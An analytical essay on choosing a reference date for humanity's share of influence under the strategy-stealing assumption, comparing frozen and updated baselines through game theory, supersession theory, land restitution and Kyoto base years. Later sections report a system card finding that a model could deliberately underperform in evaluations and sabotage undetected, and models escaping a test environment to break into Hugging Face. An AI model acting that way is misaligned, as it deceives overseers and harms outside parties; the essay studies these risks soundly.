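# When to measure humanity's baseline share of influence under the strategy-stealing assumption

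## What is the strategy-stealing assumption, and why does humanity's share need a date?

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. It concerns a contest for influence over the long-run future between humans, who have AI systems working for them, and AI systems with goals of their own. Roughly, it holds that humans could do anything such a system could do to gain influence, so humans who start with most of the influence can expect to keep most of it. Paul Christiano gave the idea its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a "strategy-stealing argument" proves that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

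Saying that humans keep their share of influence means comparing their share at two times, and the main texts on the assumption don't specify the earlier one. This earlier time is the reference date, and the share humans hold then is the baseline share, against which later gains and losses are judged. The reference date could fall in the period before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) or on the day developers deploy powerful AI. Either choice gives a frozen baseline, which stays at its value on that date. The baseline could instead be updated, meaning reset at regular intervals to whatever share humans then hold.

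### Christiano's argument

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. ("Unaligned AI" is the older term for misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend.) Suppose also that the humans split into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred competitors can expect 1% of the influence over the future, so the human groups together can expect 99%.

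The argument depends on the step "as effectively as the AI does", which the strategy-stealing assumption supplies. In Christiano's wording, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. The assumption is limited to flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. A system that wants only paperclips can turn its resources into paperclips today, whereas humans would rather hold money, land or computing power and choose afterwards. Christiano's clearest example is money, because an aligned AI can exactly copy an unaligned AI's way of making it and put the proceeds in a different bank account.

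Christiano thinks in shares rather than absolute amounts because present decisions hardly change how much there is to divide. What humanity or its successors can eventually achieve depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more, but human choices shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events play out over billions of years. Extinction aside, present decisions mainly affect how much weight different actors' preferences get.

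Christiano calls the assumption "a good enough approximation", without claiming it is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Joe Carlsmith has since argued in a talk that good values might compete badly even in a world that had solved alignment. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that he meant the assumption to be granted for the sake of argument, so that someone could say a proposed AI design would turn out acceptably if strategy-stealing worked.

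### The theorem behind it

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives a precise version of the symmetry step. It considers a game with *n* players, each of whom submits one action. The actions and *X*, a fact about the environment that no player knows, together determine each player's share. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, which means that if the players trade places and take their actions with them, their payouts trade places in the same way. Players can form coalitions, and a coalition can choose its members' actions jointly and at random.

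Then, by Taylor's Theorem 2, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least that fraction of the shares in expectation, whatever *X* turns out to be, given the policies of the other coalitions. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's case of 99%.

The proof is short. Treat all the opponents as one coalition. Since they make up at most 1/*k* of the players, the majority is large enough to split into *k* − 1 groups of exactly the opponents' size, perhaps with a few players left over. Each group draws its actions at random from the same distribution that the opponents use, independently of the other groups. Now there are *k* teams that differ in nothing but their names, so by symmetry they all expect the same payout. The payouts of all players sum to 1, which means that no team can expect more than 1/*k*. The opponents are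 one of these teams. Everything else, at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, goes to the majority. (One can also count the copies: a coalition that can field *k* copies of its opponent expects at least *k*/(*k* + 1).)

A majority can lose a small part of its share when its players don't divide evenly into copies of its opponents. With 70 of 100 players, it can field only two copies of its 30 opponents, with 10 players left over, so the theorem guarantees it two thirds rather than 70%. A toy game shows that such losses can actually happen. Five players start with one coin each and pick red or blue. Those who picked the more popular colour give their coins to those who picked the less popular one, who divide them equally. If two allies pick different colours, the other three do best by splitting two against one. The less popular colour then has two players, one ally and one of the three, who end up with 2.5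 coins each. The group of three gets only half the coins, though it has three fifths of the players. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that her bound is sharp for a similar reason, since some coalitions with nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

The guarantee disappears if humans hold less than half of all influence. Taylor's Theorem 1 constructs symmetric games in which a bare majority takes almost everything. Players who choose the same action as the majority divide the prize, but the majority picks its action at random from a very long list, so outsiders almost never guess it. If humans held 45% of all influence, the theorem would not guarantee them 45% of the future. The date on which we measure humanity's share can therefore determine whether the argument applies at all.

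Theorem 2 needs three conditions, each hard to meet in the real world. The first is symmetry, which requires that a unit of influence be worth the same no matter who holds it, human or machine. The second is a fixed total, which rules out threats to destroy part of the prize. The third is that the majority knows its opponents' policy, because it has to draw its own actions from the same distribution. The majority does not need to coordinate better than its opponents, because each copy acts alone and is no larger than they are. Taylor herself regarded the copying as the weak point. How an agent can gain resources in the real world depends on where it is and what it already has. An "action" in the theorem would therefore have to stand for a general way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, and it is not obvious how to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

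### A starting share without a starting time

The players in Taylor's game submit their actions once, the payout follows, and the only thing set beforehand is the number of players on each side. The theorem works without a start date, but anyone applying it to history has to choose when play begins and count the players at that moment.

Christiano does not choose a date for measuring humanity's share. He asks the reader to suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. This split must describe a time after the AI already exists and has got its 1% from somewhere. Humanity's 99% is thus what it holds after a first loss, which Christiano does not explain in his argument.

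Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, starts from an earlier point. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, he uses "power" for roughly what Christiano calls flexible influence, and says humanity has 100% of it at present. He reasons that for AI to become an existential threat, humanity's share would have to fall to about zero in two steps. First, humans would hand some power to an AI system by mistake and be unable to get it back, much as an investor puts money into a Ponzi scheme. Then the system would have to use that power to outgrow them. Strategy-stealing addresses only the second step. If humans have accidentally given up 10%, they can divide the rest into nine chunks of 10%, use each as the AI uses its own, and expect to keep 90%. Xu compares this to a hedge fund with a million dollars that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor, splits the rest into nine equal funds,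 and copies the competitor's strategy with each. It should end with about 90% of the combined wealth.

The mechanism is the same in both texts, and the outcomes differ only because the texts start at different times. Xu starts before the accident, so humans end up a tenth short of where they started, whereas Christiano starts after it, so they keep everything they start with.

### Two jobs for one number

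A baseline can be the starting point of a forecast or a standard for judging losses. Neither Christiano nor Xu separates the two, yet Xu's example needs both. To predict its future share of the market, his hedge fund has to start from $900,000, the money it has to invest. To tell its clients how much the managers have lost, it has to count from $1 million. Xu also uses both baselines for humanity. He forecasts from 90%, but he counts from 100% when he says that a paperclip maximiser with 10% of the power would make humans lose 10% of their influence over the future.

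Christiano uses 99% both for the share of resources humans can use to compete and for the share of the universe's resources that he says "we might hope" will go to things humans like. Measured that way, the AI's 1% never counts as a loss.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai drew a related distinction between the narrow claim that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence and the stronger claim that doing so would lead to an acceptable outcome. He thought that people, including Christiano and himself, slid from the first to the second. The narrow claim is a forecast. Judging whether the outcome is acceptable also requires a standard, and the size of the share that humans keep is at best part of that standard.

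The dispute over the reference date is almost entirely about using humanity's share as a standard, rather than as a forecast. A forecast should use the most recent share available, since an older one leaves out what has happened in the meantime. Recency has no such advantage in a standard, because choosing a later date means taking whatever happened before it as given, including things that people may want to count as losses.

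### When the date makes a difference

Under some conditions the choice would not matter. Write *h*(*t*) for the share that humans hold at time *t*, and suppose that the assumption holds at all times, starting now. Ignoring the small leak from leftover players, humans can then expect their share at any later time to be at least what it is today:

E[*h*(later) | what is known now] ≥ *h*(now)

If they also do no better than this, the inequality becomes an equation. The baseline measured today then equals the baseline we should expect to measure in five years or in fifty, so the reference date is a matter of convenience. Christiano would probably reject this extra premise for a large majority, which he thinks can often stop a minority from doing harm without having to copy it. Without the premise, the expected baseline is the same or higher at later dates.

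If later baselines tend to be lower, something in that picture has failed. Humans may lose influence before the assumption begins to hold. To copy a capable AI's strategy, people need an aligned AI that is equally capable, and until they have one, they may see strategies they can't use. They may also give influence away without a contest. In the comments, Christiano said he was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", and that this belonged on his list of failures. Such transfers count as lost influence only if the baseline is measured before they happen.

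The assumption may also hold for a while and then fail, or may never hold as well as people thought. Xu gives an example in which someone with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a rival, who then triples their money every year while the giver only doubles theirs. The giver's share of their combined wealth is 50% at the start, 40% after one year, about 12% after five and under 2% after ten. Anyone who measures the baseline in year five will take 12% as the starting point and see a much smaller loss from then on.

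Christiano's list also includes a milder case. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to influencing the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the later dynamics. But the baseline still depends on when it is measured. Humanity's share is 99% before the shift and about 90% after it, and strategy-stealing may work perfectly well from either point.

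Luck can also change humanity's share, because the theorem concerns expected shares, which are averages over all possible outcomes. Suppose a misaligned system with 2% of all influence takes a gamble with a one-in-five chance of reaching 10% and a four-in-five chance of ending with nothing. Its expected share is still 2%, so the gamble is fair to everyone else. If it wins, humans lose eight percentage points of influence even though the assumption held. An updated baseline would include the result of the gamble at the next reset, whether the system won or lost.

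The assumption as Christiano states it compares humanity as a whole with unaligned AI, and doesn't cover shifts of influence among humans. If influence moves from the public to the companies that build AI, humanity's total stays the same, so the assumption could hold fully while most people's share fell. The baseline therefore needs separate columns for the public and the developers.

### An invented history with three dates

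The figures below are invented so that every choice of baseline can be compared on the same history. "AI developers" means the companies that build the most capable systems and the people who control them. "The public" means all other humans and their institutions.

| Date | The public | AI developers | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| At deployment of powerful AI | 84% | 14% | 2% |
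| Ten years after deployment | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The example assumes that somebody has settled the separate question of how to measure influence, which might mean wealth, computing power, votes or armed force.

By deployment, the public has lost 13 points, 11 to developers and 2 to misaligned systems. Over the next ten years it loses another 14, 6 to developers and 8 to misaligned systems. At the end of that period, the public's loss is 27 points measured from a baseline before transformative AI, 14 points measured from the day of deployment, and zero if the baseline is reset on the day of measurement. If developers count as part of humanity, the losses are 10, 8 and zero.

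The table cannot show why misaligned systems went from 2% to 10%. The strategy-stealing assumption may have failed after deployment, or it may have held while the systems won a fair gamble like the one above. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to their earlier rise from 0% to 2%, because they held nothing on the earliest date and so there was no opponent to copy yet.

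## What follows if the share is frozen before transformative AI?

Under this rule, someone picks a year before AI had changed society much, records humans' share of influence that year, and judges every later share against it. If *B* is the recorded share and *h*(*t*) is the human share at a later time *t*, humanity's loss is *B* − *h*(*t*). In the three-date example, *B* is 100% because misaligned systems hold nothing on the earliest date. Ten years after deployment, humans hold 90%, so humanity is 10 percentage points short and remains so until humans win those points back.

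The same date fixes a baseline for each group of humans. Ten years after deployment, the public is 27 points below its baseline and developers are 17 points above theirs. Anyone who treats the frozen shares as a target would have to move 27 points to the public, 17 from developers and 10 from misaligned systems.

### The case for an early date

A baseline set before transformative AI captures all the influence that humanity loses to AI. If disaster is a fall in humanity's share from 100% to zero, as in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a baseline set partway through the fall misses the influence already lost, including any that people handed over willingly.

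A past date also has the practical advantage that nobody can now increase the influence they had in, for example, 2015. A date announced in advance gives companies a reason to acquire as much influence as they can before it arrives. People can still argue about which past year to use, knowing how each would suit them.

A frozen baseline can set a target that strategy-stealing would never reach. If the assumption holds perfectly from the tenth year after deployment, and humans have 90% of influence at that point, they can expect to keep 90% and stay 10 points short of the baseline forever. To close the gap, they would have to do better than the misaligned systems rather than just copy them. Christiano thinks a large majority can often do better, but an attempt to take influence back could start a fight that destroys part of what both sides want. If humans cannot dislodge the systems, the 10-point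 gap still accurately measures what humans lost, but closing it is not a useful goal.

### Whose share is it?

Freezing the share requires specifying who owns it. If humanity as a whole owns it, people born after the reference date are covered, because they join the group that holds the 100%. If the individuals alive on that date own it, anyone born later gets only what somebody passes on to them.

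Freezing the shares of separate groups also makes no allowance for influence that people fairly earn afterwards. Suppose a new political party wins an election, or a start-up sells something that millions of people want. Humanity's total does not change, but in the separate groups' accounts the winners' gain appears as somebody else's loss, just as it would if they had stolen it. Some of the developers' extra 17 points may have been fairly earned in this way.

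Value drift, the second of the eleven possible failures on Christiano's list, makes the question of ownership harder. Each generation passes its influence to the next, which wants somewhat different things. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation uses 90% of its influence as the previous one would have wished. After three generations, 73% of humanity's influence would still serve the original aims, and after ten only 35% would, even if humans held all influence throughout. An AI system that copied its goals exactly into its successors would avoid this loss, so its influence could grow relative to the influence still serving the original generation's values, without the AI taking any from humans.

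Drift counts as a loss only if the baseline share belongs to the values people held on the reference date, rather than to humans, whoever they turn out to be. On that view, people's own grandchildren are competitors who differ from misaligned systems only in degree, which few people would accept. A baseline of values from 1800 would have protected the views of people who thought slavery acceptable, and most of us are glad that their influence did not last.

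But it also seems that drift can matter. If AI systems persuaded a generation to care only about the systems' own goals, humans would formally hold all the influence but would use it to serve those goals. A defender of the early baseline probably has to say that humanity's share belongs to humans and to whatever values they come to hold by acceptable means. That position is reasonable, but it depends mostly on which means count as acceptable, and choosing a reference date can't settle that.

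The emphasis on flexible influence makes this more pressing, because the people who later decide how to use that influence may not be the people who kept it flexible. A generation that distrusts its successors has a reason to commit its influence now, before it knows enough to do so well.

### Which year?

"Before transformative AI" could mean 1950, 2015 or last year. Humanity's total share is 100% in any year when misaligned systems held no influence, so the choice among such years doesn't affect the total. The only danger is choosing a year that is too late, because misaligned systems could gain some influence well before AI transforms society, perhaps without anyone noticing. An earlier year guards against this.

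How influence is divided among humans depends on the baseline year. In 1900, European empires controlled much of Africa and Asia. In 2025, a few technology companies had influence that they did not have in 2010. Later years have better records, and fewer changes unrelated to AI have happened since. But AI developers had already gained a good deal of influence by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a baseline from that month would take those gains as given. Counting everything developers gained from AI requires an earlier year, which would also count more unrelated changes. The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't specify how to make this trade-off.

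One way to avoid the problem is to freeze only humanity's total share and divide it among humans by some other principle. Measuring the total then doesn't require choosing an exact year.

### Can an old share lose its claim?

Even a well-chosen date may lose its justification as the world changes. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, made an influential argument for this in an article about wrongs such as the taking of indigenous peoples' land. "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) argues that a situation that arose unjustly can later become just because circumstances have changed. Waldron restated the argument in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004).

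In his main example, several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone. Out of greed, group F forces group G to share its waterhole, which is unjust. Then every waterhole in the east of the plain dries up except G's. G would now have to share with its neighbours even if nobody had ever wronged it, so F's use of the water is no longer unjust.

In a further version, the original wrong helps cause the change. If the F's had stayed at home, they might have reached another waterhole in the west. Now they are stranded beside G's waterhole, and many of their small, innocent children would die on the journey. Waldron concludes that facts created by an injustice can be among the reasons why its results are no longer unjust.

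He applied this to New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840 and European technology has transformed what the land can produce. He accepts that the descendants of those who were wronged may deserve apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects reversion, the idea that land and authority should go back to those who held them in the nineteenth century. Using a frozen baseline as a target for each group would be reversion in this sense.

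The arrival of AI is plausibly a change of the relevant kind among humans, though this extrapolates from Waldron's argument, which does not discuss AI. If AI made most people's labour worthless, those who live on wages would be in the position of groups whose waterholes had dried up. The owners of land, capital and computing power might then owe wage earners a larger share than they held on the reference date, even if nobody had taken anything from them unjustly.

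AI might make almost everyone richer. That would ease competition for goods more than competition for influence, because shares of influence add up to 100% however much wealth there is.

The argument is much weaker support for a misaligned system's share. F may share the water because F's members need it. A misaligned system would need a comparable claim, and whether AI systems can have such claims is a separate question. Without one, its 10% could become just only because of what humans need. Suppose it ran a power grid and nobody could remove it without causing long blackouts. People would then have a reason to leave it in place for now. As with the stranded children, the original taking would have created that reason, and the reason would lapse once engineers had built a replacement. AI therefore weakens the claim to restore an old distribution among humans more than it weakens humanity's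 claim to have lost something.

All this could happen fast. In *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025), the philosopher Felix Lambrecht says that supersession seems to require a lot of time, and he considers only wrongs committed generations ago. But Waldron insists that the passage of time alone doesn't supersede an injustice, and in his example the waterholes dry up in a single year. If he is right, the ten years after deployment could be long enough for supersession to occur.

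An obvious objection to his view is that it rewards people who hold on to what they have taken. With AI, a developer or a misaligned system that expected old claims to lapse would have a reason to make itself indispensable quickly. Waldron replies that people should stop unjust acts and reverse them at once, and that the prospect of supersession, if anything, makes this more urgent. But once circumstances really have changed, he thinks we must do what justice then requires, and that refusing to do so as a deterrent would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

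That is a good answer about who should get the water, but it has less force against keeping a record. Recording that humanity is 10 points below where it started wrongs nobody, as long as the record isn't used to decide who must give what back.

Some of Waldron's critics similarly separate losses from remedies. Caleb Harrison argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get the original thing back but leave a claim to reparation intact. Lambrecht illustrates the distinction with a stolen bicycle. A thief who keeps it for a month owes the owner the bicycle and the money the owner spent on public transport. If the thief has destroyed the bicycle, he can't return it, but he still owes the owner something, such as money and an apology.

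Lambrecht thinks a weakness of Harrison's defence is that it makes redress depend on an injury. These theories usually define an injury as a fall in someone's well-being below some baseline. This raises the non-identity problem, because it is hard to say that an injustice made people worse off if they would never have been born without it. Lambrecht prefers to base the claim to redress on someone having been wronged, which can happen without an injury. Someone who secretly looks through your phone wrongs you even if it never does you any harm. An injury can also occur without a wrong, as when someone steps on your foot to save a child.

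Comparing current shares of influence with a frozen baseline can show only that a group has lost influence, not whether it was wronged. If a misaligned system recklessly gambles with human lives and gains nothing, it may have committed a serious wrong even though humanity's share hasn't fallen. When voters move their support from one party to another, the first party loses share without being wronged. Even someone who accepts the early baseline therefore needs further information to decide who owes what to whom.

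Other papers narrow or strengthen Waldron's thesis without overturning it. Paul Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Waldron has since said that the extent of supersession is a matter of degree. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks that Waldron pays too little attention to the legitimate expectations people form after a wrong, and that these expectations strengthen his case. If Loewe is right, the expectations of ordinary people who build their careers and savings around AI companies would be a further reason not to restore the old shares.

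### South Africa's line at 1913

South Africa uses a frozen date for land claims. Its *Restitution of Land Rights Act* (1994) allows people and communities to claim for land rights they lost after 19 June 1913 because of racially discriminatory laws or practices. The Natives Land Act took effect that day. Yanou (2006) explains in *The 1913 Cut-off Date for Restitution of Dispossessed Land in South Africa* that the 1913 act laid the foundation for later measures that squeezed the black majority, about 80% of the population, into 13% of the land.

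The date was also a compromise. Its defenders feared that older claims would overlap and revive conflicts between ethnic groups, and that claimants would struggle to prove losses without written records. Yanou finds these reasons weak. In a case brought by the Richtersveld community, the Constitutional Court determined what land rights the community had held in 1847. He also cites well-documented losses that the date excludes. In 1884 the Boers recognised 95 farms in the Thaba'Nchu area as African property, but by 1900 Barolong landowners had lost all but 54 of them through dubious mortgages. After the annexation of 1874, white settlers in Griqualand owned just 63 of about 505 farms. Merchants and speculators then demanded land as payment for debts until the Griqua were landless.

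These people lost their land through contracts, decades before the law that set the starting date for the restitution process. Similarly, many people may sign away a good part of their influence before the most memorable event in AI, such as the release of a famous system.

The Khoi and San peoples fare worst under the 1913 date. In a parliamentary report published by People's Assembly, petitioners noted that Khoisan people had lost land rights as early as 1652. Gugile Nkwinti, the minister responsible for land reform, described their omission as "more of a systematic exclusion" than a deliberate one (SAnews, *Native Land Act must benefit Khoi, San communities*, 2013). When Parliament voted in 2014 to let people lodge claims again, it kept the 1913 date, and Nkwinti promised a policy on exceptions. According to the University of Cape Town, officials usually linked this policy to the Khoi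 and San, but the policy also listed Zulu, Xhosa, Sotho, Tswana, Tsonga and Venda speakers, and exceptions for all of these groups would largely undo the 1913 cutoff.

Even with the later date, the task was very large. In a 1997 white paper, South Africa's Department of Land Affairs said that more than 3.5 million people were victims of racially based dispossession and forced removal under apartheid, or descendants of victims. The Western Cape Government estimates that people lodged 67,531 claims by the December 1998 deadline. In 2014, Nkwinti said that about 8,471 of those claims were still unsettled, This Is Africa reported.

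The Restitution Act sets conditions besides the date. Claimants must also show that racial discrimination caused their loss, and they get nothing if they received just and equitable compensation at the time. Where returning the land is impractical, they can receive money or other state-owned land instead. The Department of Land Affairs expected this to be necessary in many cities, where owners had since built on the land or sold it. A frozen baseline for AI could adopt all of these rules, which would make it less open to the complaint that it treats fair gains as theft or requires the impossible.

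The Act also covers people born later. Direct descendants can claim, and they divide what they receive by lines of succession. If one of two siblings has one child and the other has five, the only child gets half and each of the five gets a tenth. Frozen shares of influence that pass down through families would be divided the same way, even though none of the six children did anything to deserve more or less.

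### Kyoto's base year

Blaming AI for the whole difference between a frozen baseline and humanity's current share assumes that nothing else would have changed that share. The baseline is a known number, but it doesn't show what the share would have been without AI. *Against Supercession* (Sanderson 2011) counts this kind of uncertainty among Waldron's arguments against redress: nobody can verify where the victims would be now if the injustice had not occurred.

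The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, shows how badly such an assumption can fail. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, setting each limit as a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year. For most countries this was 1990, which the 1992 United Nations climate convention had already used as its reference point. Russia and Ukraine accepted limits of 100% of their 1990 emissions.

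In 1990 Russia and Ukraine were still part of the Soviet Union. After it broke up, their economies shrank and much of their heavy industry closed. By 2008 Russia's emissions were about a third below the 1990 level and Ukraine's were less than half of it. The Kyoto Protocol had set both countries' allowances at their 1990 emissions, so roughly a third of Russia's allowance and more than half of Ukraine's was surplus, which they could sell to countries that were emitting too much. Critics called these allowances "hot air" because they came from an economic collapse, not from any effort to protect the climate.

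A base year of 1997 would have removed most of the surplus, but it would also have based both countries' limits on emissions during a deep depression. Other formerly communist countries used years before 1990, when their industries had not yet declined. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. All these baselines were frozen and accurate, but countries still did better or worse depending on which one applied to them.

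The same could happen with influence. Suppose that 5 of the 27 points the public lost in the three-date example would have gone to large technology companies even if AI had stopped improving in 2015. Those 5 points would still count as part of the loss when measured against a baseline from before transformative AI, so anyone who used that baseline to calculate how much influence the public had lost because of AI would overstate the amount.

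The parties to the Kyoto Protocol eventually changed their approach to the surplus in Doha in 2012. They agreed an amendment for 2013 to 2020 under which a country had to cancel any part of its allowance for those eight years that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions from 2008 to 2010. The treaty still expressed its limits relative to the old base years, but for countries with a surplus, a more recent baseline now set the actual limit.

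## What follows if the share is measured when powerful AI is deployed?

A later reference date leaves out most changes unrelated to AI, as well as any changes AI caused before that date. In the three-date example, humans hold 98% of all influence on the day developers deploy powerful AI and 90% ten years later, so humanity is 8 percentage points short of its baseline. The 2 points that misaligned systems already held at deployment do not count as a loss. Any share humans lose after deployment counts in full, even if they lose it slowly.

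The public is 14 points below its baseline, and developers are 6 points above theirs. If people used these baselines as targets, the public would regain 6 points from developers and 8 from misaligned systems. Developers would keep the 11 points they gained before deployment, and the misaligned systems would permanently keep 2% of influence.

### Why the date suits Christiano's argument

To copy a strategy, people have to understand it and be able to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the difference between understanding and ability with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go partly by searching through a huge number of possible continuations. A person can know that AlphaGo does this and still be unable to search that way. A hedge fund might likewise discover that a rival makes money by training a machine learning model on old financial data, but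 have no engineers who could build one. If it had the rival's source code and data, it would not need the engineers.

An aligned AI as capable as the misaligned one would help with both problems, because it could work out what the other system was doing and do the same for its users. Until humans have such an AI, the strategy-stealing assumption gives them little reason to expect to keep their share. A forecast that relies on the assumption therefore can't start much before then, which is the best argument for measuring the share at deployment. Christiano's example also begins once an unaligned AI exists.

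But the people who hold influence may not be able to use the AI when it is deployed. Suppose that in the three-date example only developers can run the new systems at first. Then the only people able to copy a misaligned system's strategy hold 14% of all influence, and Taylor's Theorem 2 guarantees nothing to a coalition with less than half. The public's 84% is unprotected until the public gets access or developers use their systems on its behalf.

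The AI also has to be aligned, and its developer may not know whether it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the flagship model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In some tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But when testers pushed it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results can't establish that people had an aligned AI when Astra was released, even though OpenAI knows the release date.

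### On which day did OpenAI deploy Astra?

Even the release is hard to date to a single day. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused any internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, so the model was already running inside the company in some form. The system card describes a period of restricted internal deployment before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent, but gives no date for either stage.

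On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme called Daybreak (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Pro and Business subscribers began to get it a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Many paying users were still waiting, and OpenAI's chief executive apologised for the "messy" launch (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got Astra within days, but only in two of OpenAI's products and not in ordinary chat (Digital Trends, *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*). People on the Free and Go plans had no access for the time being (Engadget, *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*).

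Most customers also did not receive the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The date of deployment could therefore be 3 September, 4 September, 29 September or some day before 7 August. If deployment means that everybody can use the model, one could say that it has not happened yet.

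If a developer starts using a system privately only a few weeks before its public release, the choice between those two dates may not matter much. In the three-date example, misaligned systems gain 8 points in ten years, or less than a tenth of a point a month. The choice would matter more if the developer used a powerful system privately for a year or two, to make money or to build better systems, before selling it. Most of the shift in influence could then happen before the public release.

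Systems can also affect the outside world before anyone releases them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models was unreleased, and that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. If the models had kept control of something they broke into, a baseline measured at the unreleased model's launch would have included it in the models' share.

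The developer also has some control over when the share is measured. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", first because it paused its work after the attack and then to make sure the launch was safe. Those are good reasons, but a company could also change its release date for bad ones, and under this rule that would change the date on which everyone's baseline is measured.

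Measuring the share at deployment also requires deciding which model counts as the first powerful AI. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its model Mythos. Anyone who considers Mythos the first powerful AI would set the reference date months before Astra's launch.

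### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once made their legal rights depend on a similar event. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft, but only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

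The companies tried several ways to define AGI concretely. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they are a poor sign of it. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that lacked general intelligence, or give away a system that changed the world.

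Until October 2025, OpenAI could also trigger the clause by itself, as TechRadar explained. The companies then signed a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, but they would be exclusive only until AGI. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how the panel would decide.

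The panel lost most of its purpose within six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement's wording supports him, although it does not mention the clause by name.

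That proved convenient when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have ended those payments if the panel had agreed, so a great deal of money for both companies would have depended on how AGI was defined.

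Both companies knew OpenAI's technology well and could afford excellent lawyers, and they still came to prefer calendar dates to an event in the development of AI. A calendar date could serve as a baseline too. It would be certain, but it would have no particular connection to the time when humans can copy a misaligned system's strategy, and that connection was the reason for choosing deployment.

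### Is there a decisive moment at all?

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that it will arrive at different times in different fields, and that many advantages will take years to become useful because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products. He thinks a gradual transition makes preventive war between the United States and China less tempting. If he is right, influence will shift a little with each of many releases, and no single release is the natural point at which to measure everyone's share.

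Others do expect a tipping point but think we will recognise it only in hindsight. That would matter less for judging losses, since historians can date an event long after it happens. But they would need a record of who held what at the time, so someone would have to measure shares regularly before knowing which measurement would matter. By the time historians chose the date, everyone would also know which group each possible date favoured.

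### A race to the reference date

Suppose everyone agrees that each group may permanently keep the share of influence it holds on the day of deployment. A developer that raises its share from 14% to 15% the day before gets an extra 1% of all influence over the long-run future, but it would have to give up the same gain if it made it the day after.

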